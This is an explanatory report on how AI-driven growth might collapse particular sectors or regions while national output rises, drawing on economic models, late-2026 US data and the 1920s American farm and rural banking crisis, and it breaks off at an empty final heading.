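# Local economic collapse during AI-driven growth and the risk of political instability

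## The question and the terms it needs

Local economic collapse during AI-driven growth is a scenario in which artificial intelligence (AI) raises a country's total output while particular industries, occupations or regions lose much of their income. Such losses might cause banks to fail, turn voters against governments or strengthen extremist movements. People who work on the risks of advanced AI also worry that political turmoil would disrupt the slow work of writing and enforcing rules for the technology. The usual comparisons are the American farm crisis of the 1920s and the surge of Chinese imports after 1990, because in both cases a sector or a set of regions declined while the national economy grew.

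The worry rests on a chain of four claims:

1. AI raises the total output of the economy.
2. One sector or region collapses all the same.
3. The collapse produces bank failures, political backlash or extremism.
4. These damage careful AI governance.

Any link can fail on its own. For example, AI may add less to output than its makers expect. Staff economists at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, found that AI had only a small effect on productivity growth, and thought the recent pickup in productivity probably had causes older than generative AI (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*). They did most of the analysis by June 2026, when most firms used AI lightly or not at all, so the finding is better evidence of how far AI had spread than of what it can do.

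The second link fails if output rises without any sector collapsing. This could happen if firms use AI to produce more with their current employees, or if the work is hard to automate. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, a May 2026 essay on how American voters might react to AI job losses, cites the economists Alex Imas and Soumitra Shukla's point that a job is a bundle of tasks, and the more complex the bundle, the harder it is to automate all of it.

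A collapse may also have no wider consequences. The third link breaks if the local banks have enough capital to absorb their bad loans and the people who lost work blame their employer or nobody in particular. But political trouble can start without a collapse. Leicht, in *AI & Jobs*, observes that anxiety about losing work usually drives politics more than the losses do, in which case backlash could start in places where hardly anyone has lost a job to AI.

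The fourth link is the hardest to judge, because its effect might be the opposite. Sterri, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, argues that widespread displacement could mobilise labour movements around the world against AI, strongly enough to win and keep a ban on risky development. Anyone who wants such a ban would see that unrest as helpful. Leicht, in *AI Policy & Labor Politics*, sees a dilemma for advocates of AI safety. A likely reason is that angry workers add votes for regulation, but they are voting to protect jobs, and a law that protects jobs may do nothing about dangerous systems.

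The whole chain can be unlikely even if each of its four links is likely. If each link had a 70% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, the chance of all four holding would be 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24%. Nobody knows the real figures, and this calculation leaves out other routes to the same outcome, such as backlash from anxiety alone.

### Economic terms

*Aggregate growth* is a rise in the output or income of a whole economy, whoever receives it. An economy still grows in aggregate if one company's profits rise by $10 billion while a region's wages fall by $5 billion. A *sectoral collapse* is a large, lasting fall in the income, employment or asset values of one industry or occupation. A single bad year does not count. The definition includes asset values because banks lend against land, buildings and firms, and a fall in the value of this collateral can hurt a lender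 before any borrower misses a payment.

*Displacement* is the loss of a job or of work because machines, software or imports have replaced it. A layoff in an ordinary recession does not count. *Exposure* is an estimate of how much a shock could affect a worker, job or place, not a measure of harm already done. For example, computer programming ranks among the most exposed occupations in the AI company Anthropic's Economic Index, but a programmer may lose the job, keep it, or earn more by doing it faster.

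Research on local shocks in the United States often uses the *commuting zone*, a group of counties within which most people both live and work. It serves as a local labour market because someone who loses a job can look for another anywhere in the zone without moving house. The *China shock* is the surge of Chinese imports into rich countries from the 1990s to about 2010, together with its local effects.

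In *debt deflation*, prices and incomes fall but debts do not, so the debts become harder to repay. A household that earns $8,000 a month and pays $2,000 on its mortgage spends a quarter of its income on the loan. If its income halves, the same payment takes half. When many borrowers in one place sell what they own to keep up with their payments, the sales push local prices down further and make the remaining debts even harder to repay.

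### A worked example

If a sector has 2% of a country's jobs and AI eliminates half of them over a few years, the country loses 0.02 × 0.5, or 1% of all jobs. If other sectors add 2% in the same years, total employment rises. Output need not fall, since software does the work that the employees did.

Now take a commuting zone with 100,000 jobs, of which the same sector supplies 25,000. Half of those go, a direct loss of 12,500 jobs, or 12.5%. The people who held them used to spend their wages in local shops and on local services. If each lost job costs half a job more in such businesses, another 6,250 disappear, and the total is:

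0.25 × 0.5 × (1 + 0.5) = 0.1875

That is about 19% of all jobs in the zone. The extra half job is an assumption, and the true figure would vary by place. Shops lose less where displaced workers have savings or find remote work.

The sector suffers the same loss in both calculations, and only the location of its jobs differs. If they were spread evenly over the country, every zone would lose 1% of its jobs directly and 1.5% including the knock-on effect, which most places could absorb. Concentration also limits how many places can suffer. A sector with 2% of national jobs can supply a quarter of the jobs only in places that together hold at most 8% of the country's employment (0.02 ÷ 0.25). The places with the other 92% would see little direct effect.

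It would barely show up in national statistics either. According to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026), the Labor Department cut 78,000 jobs from its earlier counts for September and October. The imaginary zone's entire loss is less than a quarter of that correction. The unemployment rate can also mislead, because it counts only people who are looking for work and so falls when some of them give up.

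### Three grades of instability

*Backlash* means political demands or votes against a change and against the people whom voters blame for it. Dislike in an opinion poll is not enough. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* uses a similar definition to argue, in May 2026, that Americans were anxious about AI but that no backlash had begun. By November there was something closer to a backlash. Huang (2026) reports in *The China Shock in the AI Era* that local measures to limit data centres, which house the computers that run AI, won more than 70% of the vote in 30 contests. These votes count as backlash under this definition, but it is unclear how much of the opposition concerned jobs, since Huang lists electricity and water as well as displacement among Americans' worries about AI.

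Political instability comes in three grades of seriousness, and evidence about one does not carry over to the next.

The mildest is voting against incumbents, which is an ordinary part of democracy in hard times. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* cites recent estimates suggesting that each added percentage point of unemployment goes with a loss of about one point in the incumbent party's vote share. The essay predicts a real populist backlash once unemployment has risen by two points and the public has a clear story that AI is to blame, though it calls the threshold arbitrary. The 1% job loss in the worked example would stay below that threshold even if every displaced worker remained unemployed. There are two reasons to be cautious about the vote-share estimate. First, it comes from periods when unemployment mostly rose as growth fell, so it may be a poor guide to a boom. Second, the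 essay draws on work by Stephen Ansolabehere, Marc Meredith and Erik Snowberg showing that voters judge the economy partly by how people like themselves are doing, so job losses could influence many voters who still have their jobs.

Populist gains within democratic rules are more serious. *Populism* is politics that sets a virtuous people against a corrupt elite. A populist party can win an election, rewrite economic policy, lose the next election and leave office. *The anti-AI backlash is an anti-elite backlash* quotes the writer Jasmine Sun's definition of "AI populism" as a worldview in which AI is an elite political project that people should resist, however useful it may be as a tool. The essay expresses doubt that most people are forming such a worldview.

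The most serious grade is *extremism*, meaning support for parties or acts that reject democratic rules or use violence and, in the worst case, the breakdown of democracy. The standard example is Germany. Transformer's *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* puts unemployment there at just above 30% in 1933, the year Hitler took power. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can.) But mass unemployment has had very different political results elsewhere. In the United States, the same depression led to the New Deal, which Roosevelt's advisers designed under pressure from populist movements and strikes. In Portugal, Greece and Spain, Transformer notes, trust in political institutions fell as unemployment rose in the early 2010s, yet all three remained democracies. These slumps were all national, so they provide little direct evidence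 about a region that collapses while the rest of the country prospers.

Dafoe (2022) defines AI governance descriptively, as the policies, norms, laws and institutions that shape how people build and deploy AI, and normatively, as the hope that these lead to good decisions. *Careful AI governance* is a narrower term for rules, testing and oversight that address the serious risks of advanced AI, and that governments make with time to weigh the evidence. A ban on AI in call centres would be AI governance in Dafoe's descriptive sense, but it would do nothing about a system that could help someone build a weapon. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* warns that in a populist wave, governments might adopt whatever measures were closest to hand, such as blunt bans on AI in whole sectors or punitive taxes on computing power. A frightened legislature could pass such damaging measures without being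 extremist or undemocratic.

### Two kinds of AI crisis

"AI crisis" can refer to two different events. AI can succeed and ruin the industries whose work it takes over, or it can fall short of investors' expectations, and the investment boom can go bust. This report is about the first, but a bust is relevant where it would make the local damage worse.

The best-known picture of ruinous success is *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026), a fictional memo by the investment research firm CitriniResearch. It is dated June 2028, when US unemployment has reached 10.2% and the S&P 500 index of large companies has fallen 38% from its peak. Damage once called "sector-specific" has spread to the whole economy, partly through housing. In Fortune's (2026) summary, professionals with excellent credit records permanently lose their earning power, and the $13 trillion mortgage market begins to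 break down. The memo describes how this could happen but is not evidence that it would. It does show that a stock market crash alone would not be enough to identify which crisis had arrived, because share prices fall in this scenario even though AI works.

Local collapse during an AI boom would have different politics from a general depression. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* points out that the New Deal was possible partly because the Depression had hurt the financial elite as well as farmers and the unemployed. If AI succeeds, its owners grow richer and more powerful while other people lose their work and are angry at being shut out of the boom.

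In late 2026 the United States had fast growth, high inflation and weak hiring. Output grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, and prices in October were 3.8% higher than a year before (Brown 2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*). Employers shed 6,000 jobs in November, and unemployment fell to 4.0% only because the workforce shrank by about 178,000; wages rose more slowly than prices (Rainey 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*). AI contributed less to growth than the scale of data-centre building suggests. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the economist Jason Furman (2026) estimates its effect using the Federal Reserve's main model of the economy. He estimates that by the third quarter, spending on data centres had risen above its earlier trend by 1.3% of gross domestic product (GDP), but about one point of that went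 on imported equipment, which adds nothing to US GDP. The building had therefore raised GDP by only about 0.3%. Together with the accompanying stock market boom, which leads shareholders to spend more because they feel richer, it had raised GDP by about 0.6% and lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points. These estimates exclude any gains from AI making workers more productive, which Furman judges "debatable and not large" so far.

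These estimates concern the first link of the chain. Most of the growth that AI had measurably brought by then came from building it and from hopes for its profits, and a boom of that sort can reverse. In Furman's simulation, an end to the building together with the loss of the stock gains takes about half a percentage point off growth in the following year and a quarter point in the year after, far short of a recession. Econbrowser's *An AI Boom Reversal* (2026) reaches a similar view with a simpler calculation. It cites an estimate that American households spend about 2.7 cents more for each extra dollar of share wealth. At that rate, a $3 trillion fall in share values would cut spending by about $81 billion a year, around a quarter of 1% of GDP. The post adds that a disorderly fall would raise uncertainty and depress demand further, and it acknowledges that its forecast is uncertain. *Downside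 Risk to the Stock Market and Consumption* (Mitra and Rapach, 2026) considers deeper falls of 25, 35 and 50% in the S&P 500 and projects declines in consumer spending large enough to matter for the business cycle.

Even a mild national slowdown makes things harder for a region already losing its main industry, because displaced workers have fewer places to move to and governments collect less tax to help them with. Politics can also affect markets. *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that AI shares sold off in early November after midterm voters backed limits on data centres, and that the S&P 500 fell 4.4%. By 20 November the index was more than 10% below its October high. *Bruising sell-off in artificial intelligence stocks continued* (Troise and Veiga, 2026) attributed this partly to doubts about high valuations and heavy spending, doubts that the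 election results had made worse.

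## Theory: how one sector can collapse while the economy grows

A technology that makes people more productive can leave them poorer if buyers do not want much more of what they make. The relevant measure is the *price elasticity of demand*, roughly the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. Suppose the elasticity is 0.3 at every price, a low figure of the kind typical for staple foods, and producers bring 10% more to market. They can sell it all only if the price falls to 1.10^(−1/0.3), or about 73% of its old level. Their revenue is the new quantity times the new price:

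1.10 × 0.73 ≈ 0.80

The farmers produce a tenth more and earn a fifth less. If the elasticity of demand is 2, the price falls by only about 5%, and revenue rises by about 5%. Total output grows in both cases, but when demand is inelastic, most of the benefit goes to buyers and the producers lose income. A single farmer cannot avoid the loss by producing less, because one farm's harvest is too small to move the price.

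Jobs follow a similar rule. *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (Bessen, 2019) starts from the fact that an industry's employment equals the amount buyers want divided by output per worker. If competition makes firms pass the whole cost saving on to buyers, each 1% rise in productivity changes employment by roughly (elasticity of demand − 1)%. A 10% rise in productivity therefore cuts jobs by about 6.5% when the elasticity is 0.3 and increases them by 10% when it is 2.

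Whether a sector shrinks or collapses depends largely on whether its workers can leave. In Bessen's calculation, workers leave the industry with inelastic demand until those who remain earn the going wage, and the industry loses 6.5% of its jobs. In the earlier calculation nobody leaves, so when the industry loses 20% of its revenue, its workers' earnings also fall by a fifth.

An industry's elasticity can also change over time. During the nineteenth century, the output of each American cotton textile worker rose nearly thirtyfold, but people bought a hundred times as much cloth, so employment grew. Employment later shrank, from over 300,000 production workers in 1958 to 16,000 in 2011. Bessen argues that this happened because people value some uses of a product more than others. When cloth is expensive, they buy one set of clothes, and if the price falls they start buying cloth for many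 new uses, such as curtains. Once they have cloth for nearly everything, a further price cut increases sales only a little. Employment in the steel and car industries rose and fell in the same way.

Services that AI makes cheap could be at either stage. Many people who need legal advice cannot afford it, so a lower price might bring in many new clients. But a household files one tax return a year however little it costs. Even elastic demand may not save the jobs, because Bessen's model covers technology that helps workers produce more, whereas some AI does the whole task. In the simulation in *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026), product demand determines how many openings exist, but AI "applicants" win many of them. Human employment drops when AI arrives and levels off after recovering about half the loss, with AI doing about a third of the work. In the model of a developing economy in *Cheaper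 AI, More Informality?* (2026), however, employment in registered firms grows immediately, even though AI replaces labour there, provided households readily switch their spending to those firms from informal sellers.

### Why people and capital stay

An insurance claims handler with twenty years' experience earns more than a beginner because of knowledge that other occupations do not pay for. Changing occupation means giving up that premium and often paying for training. Moving to another city adds the costs of transport, a job search and new housing. Young people have more working years to recover these costs, so they tend to leave first.

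A local collapse also makes leaving harder. A family that needs to sell its house to pay for the move gets less for it because its neighbours are selling too. Much of the capital, such as specialised buildings and machines, cannot move at all. Its owners have already paid for it and will keep using it as long as the revenue covers the running costs. Output therefore stays high even when the price is low, which keeps the price low.

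### The mobility trap

*Sectoral Imbalances and Long Run Crises* (Delli Gatti, Gallegati, Stiglitz and colleagues, 2012) models this, mainly to explain the Great Depression and the slump after 2008. In the model, the economy has two sectors, farming and manufacturing, and labour is the only input.

In the first version, people can move freely. A factory worker produces *m* and earns *m*. A farm worker produces *a* units of food, which sell at price *p*, and so earns *p* × *a*. Moving to a factory job costs a fraction *f* of the factory wage, spread over the years. If farm pay fell below what a mover could earn after that cost, people would leave, so:

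*p* × *a* = (1 − *f*) × *m*

If factories pay $50,000 and moving from farm to factory work costs 10% of that wage, farm pay is $45,000. If farm productivity doubles, the price of food halves and farm pay stays at $45,000. Surplus farm workers take factory jobs, food is cheaper for everyone, and nobody is worse off.

The second version changes one assumption. Movers must pay the whole cost in advance, and only some have the savings. Suppose higher productivity makes 60 of 1,000 farm workers surplus. If 8% can afford to go, 80 people could leave and the sector adjusts as before. If a few bad years have reduced that share to 4%, only 40 can leave. The other 20 stay and keep producing, and nothing now keeps farm pay near the factory wage. Prices and incomes fall, so even fewer people can save enough to move the following year. Eventually migration may almost stop, and each further gain in productivity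 makes the people who remain poorer.

The damage then spreads to the cities because farm households buy fewer manufactured goods. This lowers urban wages, or employment if wages cannot fall, and city workers in turn spend less on food. In the model's "normal" case, where food demand responds little to price or income, higher farm productivity leaves workers in both sectors worse off.

The paper argues that a fall in food prices reduces total spending, even though food buyers gain what farmers lose, because the losers cut their spending by more than the winners increase theirs. Poor households with no savings have to cut back at once. Better-off households spend less of each extra dollar, and may wait to see whether the low prices last. Rural banks also get into trouble, so farmers cannot borrow to get through the bad years.

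This answer is plausible for poor farmers but less certain for AI. A displaced lawyer may have savings to cover living expenses and a move. But *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (Chen, 2026) cites estimates that the top fifth of American earners account for between 47 and 65% of consumer spending, so even a modest cut in high earners' spending would be noticeable. The gains from AI might also go to the owners of AI companies, who probably spend less of each extra dollar than ordinary shoppers do.

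The sector's size also matters. Farm families made up about 30% of the American population in 1920, so their losses could depress the whole economy. A sector with 2% of the jobs could trap its own workers while national demand hardly changed. This is the second link in the chain from AI growth to damaged governance. However, according to the paper, a widening pay gap can start people moving again if some workers can raise money more cheaply than others.

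### Debt deflation

The trap doesn't require borrowing, but debt makes it worse. In an imaginary example, a bookkeeping firm owns its office in a town where many firms do similar work. AI reduces the firm's revenue by only 20%, the same loss as in the elasticity example.

| Thousands of dollars | Before | Revenue falls 20% | Neighbours sell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue | 500 | 400 | 400 |
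| Running costs | 380 | 380 | 380 |
| Income before debt payments | 120 | 20 | 20 |
| Yearly debt payments | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Value of the office | 1,000 | 1,000 | 700 |
| Debt | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| Office value minus debt | 400 | 400 | 100 |
| Most the bank will lend (70% of office value) | 700 | 700 | 490 |

The firm has lost a fifth of its revenue but five-sixths of its income, because its running costs have not changed. That income is now $40,000 a year less than its debt payments. If it were the only firm in trouble, it could sell the office for $1 million, repay the $600,000 it owes the bank and keep $400,000. But its neighbours are in the same position, and their sales push the price down to $700,000. The bank would now lend only $490,000 against the building, so the firm cannot refinance its debt. If the price falls below $600,000, the bank loses money as well.

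Banks then pass the loss on to other borrowers by lending less. A bank that must hold $8 of capital for every $100 of loans can support only $87.50 of loans after it loses $1 of that capital. Firms unconnected to bookkeeping find it harder to borrow, and some of them sell property too.

Under Chen's assumptions, a borrower whose income is one and a half times the required debt payments has roughly a 2% chance of defaulting within a year. A permanent 20% fall in income raises that chance to about 18%, and a 30% fall raises it to about 40%. For this to cause a wider crisis, many borrowers must lose income together, the loss must last, and lenders must be unable or unwilling to ease the terms. Outside buyers can also stop the process, since prices may hold if a growing company wants the empty offices. Even severe damage can stay local. Chen points out that house prices fell by 30% in Houston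 in the 1980s oil bust and by 40% in Detroit in the 2000s without either city's troubles necessarily setting off a national crisis.

### Displacement and new tasks

The discussion so far has treated the rest of the economy as a place where workers might move. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019), the best-known economic account of automation, examines whether there is work for them there. It treats production as a set of tasks that firms allocate to people or machines. When machines take over tasks that people used to do, workers' share of income falls, and demand for labour may fall as well. New tasks that only people can do have the opposite effect, which the paper calls reinstatement.

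Suppose people do 60 of 100 equally valuable tasks and machines take over 6 of those 60. Labour's share of income falls from 60% to 54%. If output grows by 11%, workers' total income stays about the same, since 54% of 111 is about 60. If output grows by less than that, workers as a group lose income even though the economy has grown. Restoring their share to 60% would take 15 new tasks done by people (69 out of 115).

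Past automation has usually come with new tasks that reinstate workers. But Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute the slower growth of American employment over the three decades before their paper to faster displacement, weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth. Their evidence predates generative AI, so it doesn't show what AI will do. It is also national, and new tasks in one city do little for people who cannot afford to leave another. Reinstatement could therefore keep national employment high while a region stayed in the mobility trap.

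### When lost wages reduce demand

Displaced workers are also customers, and when they cut their spending, the firm that automated bears only part of the lost sales. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) illustrates this with a worker who costs $100 a day and AI that can do the same tasks for $30. The employer saves $70 by automating. The worker recovers $30 of the lost pay through another job or benefits, and would have spent half of the other $70 on the industry's products, so the industry loses $35 in sales. If seven firms share the market equally, the one that automated loses only $5 of this.

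Each firm therefore automates more than would be best for all of them. With very many firms, automation reaches twice the level that would maximise their joint profits. No firm gains by holding back alone, even if every manager sees the problem coming. The baseline model assumes that wages are fixed and that owners spend nothing on the industry's products. Relaxing these assumptions reduces the problem but does not remove it. If displaced workers end up in better-paid jobs, firms automate too little instead. The paper calls this unlikely, because workers displaced in the past have suffered large and lasting losses of earnings.

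The logic may be even stronger for a single town, because a company that sells nationwide loses almost nothing when its former employees stop going to local restaurants. But firms in the model decide only once, so the model explains why they might automate too much without showing that automation would lead to more automation.

Chen's model, published in March 2026, adds that feedback. When labour's share of income falls, consumer spending falls with it, because workers spend more of each dollar than owners of capital do. Weak sales squeeze profits, and firms respond by automating faster. The change in labour's share at any moment has three parts:

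change in labour's share = − direct replacement by AI − extra replacement caused by weak sales + new tasks

If new tasks appear fast enough, labour's share does not fall. If they appear more slowly but AI capability grows below a threshold rate, the share declines and settles at a lower level. New tasks raise this threshold, but if AI capability grows faster than it, the feedback drives the share towards zero unless the government intervenes.

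The idea is coherent, but Chen's threshold is not reliable. Chen's parameter values imply a threshold of about 44% annual growth in AI capability, or slightly more once new tasks are included, yet the simulated labour share collapses in the "extreme" scenario, where growth is only 40%. The stability condition in the proof, as written, also becomes easier to meet as AI replaces workers faster, which is the reverse of what Chen sets out to prove. Some assumptions strengthen the feedback. Chen assumes that owners of capital spend 15 cents of each extra dollar, though the estimates cited in the paper are 30 to 40 cents, and acknowledges that more realistic figures would make a spiral less likely.

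The data give the model little support. Chen compares wage growth across 22 broad groups of occupations between 2019 and 2023 and finds that wages grew more slowly in those more exposed to AI. But the same was true between 2015 and 2019, before generative AI was in wide use. The additional slowdown after 2019 is not statistically significant, and employment shows no clear relationship with exposure. The slower wage growth could therefore be the early stages of a spiral or part of an older trend in white-collar pay.

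Falling prices also counteract the spiral. If AI makes many products cheaper, a household can live as well as before on a lower income. But its mortgage payment stays the same, which is one reason debt matters so much in these arguments.

### What interest rates can and cannot do

A central bank sets one interest rate for the whole country. In a country with 160 million jobs, the loss of 19,000 jobs in the imaginary commuting zone would raise unemployment by about 0.01 percentage points. A central bank would not cut rates for that, especially when inflation is high.

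Even an interest rate cut would do little for the bookkeeping firm. If its loan had a floating rate, a cut of two percentage points would save it about $12,000 a year, but it is $40,000 short. It could not refinance at a lower rate either, because its office is no longer worth enough to secure a new loan.

A country with its own currency can also let the currency fall, which raises what its exporters earn in local money and reduces their debts relative to their income. Delli Gatti and colleagues note that Australia and Argentina limited the damage this way early in the Depression, while members of the euro could not after 2008. An American region is in the same position as Greece or Spain was, since it shares a currency with places that are doing well.

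In a broad slump, lower rates are much more useful. They reduce payments for borrowers everywhere, support property prices and make it less likely that a shortage of credit will bring down sound firms. They also help the trapped region indirectly, because employers elsewhere start hiring again. But Chen calls rate cuts necessary but insufficient, since they cannot create new tasks or restore labour's share of income. Delli Gatti and colleagues make a similar point about the years after 2008, when American short-term rates were below inflation and the economy was still weak. In their model, public spending raises employment in the cities and incomes on the farms even though the original problem is structural. Governments can also direct spending to one region, which a central bank cannot do with its interest rate. Some fiscal support is automatic, as local people claim unemployment benefits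 and pay less tax. Chen expects new transfer programmes to take one to three years and retraining three to ten, and a local bank may fail before then.

### From possible to likely

These models show under what conditions a sector can collapse because it became more productive. They do not show how likely this is, because their results depend heavily on their assumptions. Chen takes one important figure, the sensitivity of jobs to AI, from work by Acemoglu that found AI would add only about 0.7 to 1.6% to GDP over a decade. Chen's rapid scenario adds faster adoption, feedback from weak sales, and spending concentrated among high earners, and labour's share falls by 20 to 40%. Without those additions, the model gives roughly Acemoglu's modest result.

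Chen also ran the model 2,000 times with different combinations of values. In the middle case, new tasks absorbed the displaced workers, but about 14% of the runs produced a severe fall in demand. That share depends on the ranges Chen chose to sample, so it is not the probability of a crisis. Allowing for faster AI growth would raise it, even with no new evidence about the economy.

Comparison with past events is a better test, though a difficult one. In *Technical change, sectoral dislocation and barriers to labor mobility*, Valentini, Arlotti and colleagues (2017) examined whether the mobility trap fits the evidence from the slump after 2008. Their work included what they describe as a first attempt to compare the roles of economic structure and financial shocks across countries. Countries differ in too many ways for such a comparison to isolate the trap. Isolating it would require knowing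 how many displaced workers wanted to leave but could not afford to, a number that no model can provide.

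## A historical case: American farms and rural banks in the 1920s

The American farm crisis of the 1920s followed a wartime boom. The First World War disrupted European farming, the Russian Revolution made another large source of grain uncertain, and American farmers benefited from the resulting shortage. The average price of 11 major crops rose by 160% between 1914 and 1919, according to *Banking on the Boom, Tripped by the Bust* (Jaremski and Wheelock, 2018). *The Anatomy of a Credit Crisis* (Rajan and Ramcharan, 2012) reports that farmland values rose too, by 68% between 1914 and 1920.

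Much of this land changed hands on credit. A buyer often paid 10% down, borrowed half the price from a bank and covered the rest with a second mortgage, sometimes from the seller. Most loans required only interest payments until the whole sum fell due, and borrowers counted on refinancing. Bank loans fell due in less than three years on average. Mortgage debt on farms run by their owners grew from $2.3 billion in 1910 to $5.4 billion in 1920. One regulator, the Federal Farm Loan Board, resisted by telling appraisers for a new group of federal land banks it supervised to value land on its past earnings. It capped loans at $100 an acre in some areas where land had sold for more than $400. But the land banks held only about 3% of farm mortgage debt, and most other lenders were less cautious.

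European farms recovered sooner than American farmers and their lenders expected. Between May and December 1920, wheat fell from $3.08 to $1.68 a bushel and corn from $2.00 to 76 cents. Farm income dropped by 60% between 1919 and 1921, while farmers' debts stayed the same. Before the 1920s, lenders had never foreclosed on more than 3.2 farms per thousand in a year. From 1921 to 1940, a period that includes the Great Depression, they foreclosed on an average of 17.5 per thousand a year. *Commodity Price Shocks and Financial Stability* (Messer and Rieder, 2024) also reports that 5,712 banks suspended operations between 1921 and 1929, about a fifth of the number open in 1920. Meanwhile, the cities prospered. After a sharp recession in 1920–21, national output grew by more than a third between 1922 and 1929.

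Bank failures increased as farm incomes recovered, when one would expect them to decline. Farm incomes were back at their 1916 level by 1922 and rose another 45% by 1929. Rajan and Ramcharan count 816 bank failures in 1921–23 and 2,486 in 1927–29. The Federal Reserve's series, which yields the total of 5,712, shows a smaller rise, from about 1,500 to about 1,800.

### Why some counties suffered more

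Rajan and Ramcharan attribute this to debt. Lending was local in 1920 because most states banned or restricted bank branches and few farmers could deal with a bank more than a few miles away. The two economists could therefore treat each county as a small separate economy and use its number of banks to measure how easily people there could borrow. They estimated each county's exposure to the boom from the crops it grew in 1910 and the later world prices of those crops.

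Within the same state, a county at the 75th percentile for number of banks had land prices 41% higher in 1920 than one at the 25th. This gap overstates the effect of credit, because fertile land attracts banks. When Rajan and Ramcharan controlled for crop values, rainfall, population and similar factors, the estimated effect shrank to about 40% of its original size.

State borders provided a better test of whether bank lending raised land prices. A bank could easily lend across a county line but not across a state line, though soil and rainfall are usually similar on both sides. Banks within 40 miles in the same state had about four times the effect on land prices of equally close banks in another state. If banks were merely a sign of good land, the state they were in should not have mattered. The borders of Federal Reserve districts, some of which cut through states, gave a similar result.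 National banks, which had federal charters, could not make farm loans across these borders and had no detectable effect on land prices on the other side, whereas state-chartered banks could lend across them and did have an effect.

Easy credit also magnified the crop boom's effect on land prices. The same rise in crop prices raised land prices more than twice as much in a county at the 75th percentile for number of banks as in one at the 25th. Credit seems to have done little to raise productivity, since crop yields showed no consistent relationship with the number of banks.

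After 1920, land prices fell more in counties with more banks. Counties with more debt per acre also had more bank failures, and the link was about ten times as strong for the part of the debt predicted by the number of banks. A county's exposure to the crop boom did not predict bank failures once debt was taken into account. The damage lasted for decades. In 1960, land was about 30% cheaper in a county that had been at the 75th percentile for number of banks in 1920 than in one that had been at the 25th. Counties where more banks had failed in the 1920s still had slightly fewer banks in 1972.

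The border tests are strong evidence that credit inflated land prices. The long-run results are less certain, because many other differences between counties could have affected them over forty years. Because the method compares counties with one another, it shows where the crisis was worst, but not how much smaller the national crisis would have been with tighter lending.

### New banks and state rules

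Jaremski and Wheelock followed nearly 15,000 individual banks in farming states between 1908 and 1920. High crop prices attracted new banks, about three-fifths of which opened in towns that had no bank in 1910. North Dakota ended up with one bank for every 756 people. The new state-chartered banks lent more aggressively than older banks, and all new banks together accounted for about a third of the growth in lending between 1914 and 1920.

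State rules strongly affected how much banks expanded during the boom. Where a new bank needed more than $10,000 in capital, a given rise in crop prices increased the number of new state banks by only about half as much, and lending also grew more slowly. Eight states guaranteed deposits through funds to which every insured bank contributed at the same rate, however risky its loans. Depositors therefore had less reason to avoid a reckless bank, and insured banks expanded faster in response to the boom. All eight funds collapsed, most of them without fully repaying depositors.

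The banks that had expanded most were the most likely to close between 1920 and 1924. A doubling of local land values during the 1910s raised a state bank's chance of closing by about 11 percentage points, and the effect of rising land values was four times as large for insured banks as for uninsured ones. Closures then pushed land prices down further. In a typical comparison, land values fell 2 to 4 percentage points more in a county with one or two more closures. This is evidence of the feedback that debt deflation requires, but the effect is small compared with the average fall of 27% across the states between 1920 and 1925. Most of that fall had other causes, mainly the drop in crop prices.

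### Bad loans or lost deposits

In the usual account, farmers defaulted, land lost its value and the losses wiped out the banks' capital. *Why Do Banks Fail?* (Alston, Grove and Wheelock, 1994) supports this account, finding that farm foreclosures helped to predict bank failures across states, especially in rural areas. But banks held only about 15% of farm mortgage debt, and a first mortgage was fairly safe. Suppose a farmer bought land for $10,000 with $1,000 in cash, a $5,000 first mortgage from a bank and a $4,000 second mortgage from another lender. If the land's value fell by 27% to $7,300, the bank could still recover its $5,000, while the holder of the second mortgage would lose $1,700.

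Messer and Rieder (2025) conclude in *Income Shocks and the Mechanics of Bank Distress* that defaults and withdrawals both harmed banks, but that lost deposits were the main cause of their distress. Farmers withdrew savings to pay their debts and living costs, and those who gave up their farms took their remaining savings with them. In the year to April 1921, banks in agricultural counties lost 11% of their deposits, compared with 4.4% in non-agricultural counties.

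A hypothetical rural bank has $275,000 of deposits, about the average for a state bank where branches were illegal, and $35,000 of its own capital. It has lent $250,000 and keeps $60,000 in cash. If depositors withdraw 11% of their money in a year, the bank loses half its cash. A second such year leaves it with almost none, and it has to demand repayment from farmers who have no money. Bad loans could also ruin it without any withdrawals, since losing 14% of its loans would use up all its capital.

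The 2024 draft of Messer and Rieder's study uses foreclosure records from 485 counties to compare withdrawals and loan losses as causes of bank failure. The draft is preliminary, and its exact estimates may change. Falling deposits predicted bank suspensions even after accounting for foreclosures. In data on individual banks, foreclosures no longer predicted closure once deposits were included, but deposits still did. Withdrawals did less harm in states where a larger share of deposits was in Federal Reserve member banks, which could borrow from the Federal Reserve. Based on the official explanations for 235 national bank failures between 1920 and 1926, Messer and Rieder attribute 54 to withdrawals or a shortage of cash and 37 to losses on loans and other assets.

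However, foreclosures are an incomplete measure of bad loans. In 1920, according to Rajan and Ramcharan's figures, banks had $1.4 billion in loans secured on farmland but $5.3 billion in other farm loans, such as seasonal credit and loans against livestock. A bank could lose heavily on these other loans without any foreclosures nearby. Deposits may therefore look more important partly because foreclosures don't capture losses on most farm loans.

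Depositors may also have been leaving banks that were already in trouble. In *Bank Failures*, Correia, Luck and Verner (2026) examined national banks that failed between 1880 and 1934. Banks that lost more than 7.5% of their deposits just before failing had weakened about as much beforehand as those with smaller losses. In related work, Correia, Luck and Verner (2026) found that runs usually destroyed only weak banks. Strong banks survived by getting help from other banks, raising capital or temporarily refusing to pay out cash. Most of the banks that failed in the 1920s had state charters, so the evidence on national banks may not apply fully to them. The most likely explanation is that the fall in farm income damaged loans and deposits together, and that withdrawals often determined when a weakened bank closed.

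### From the farm bloc to the tariff

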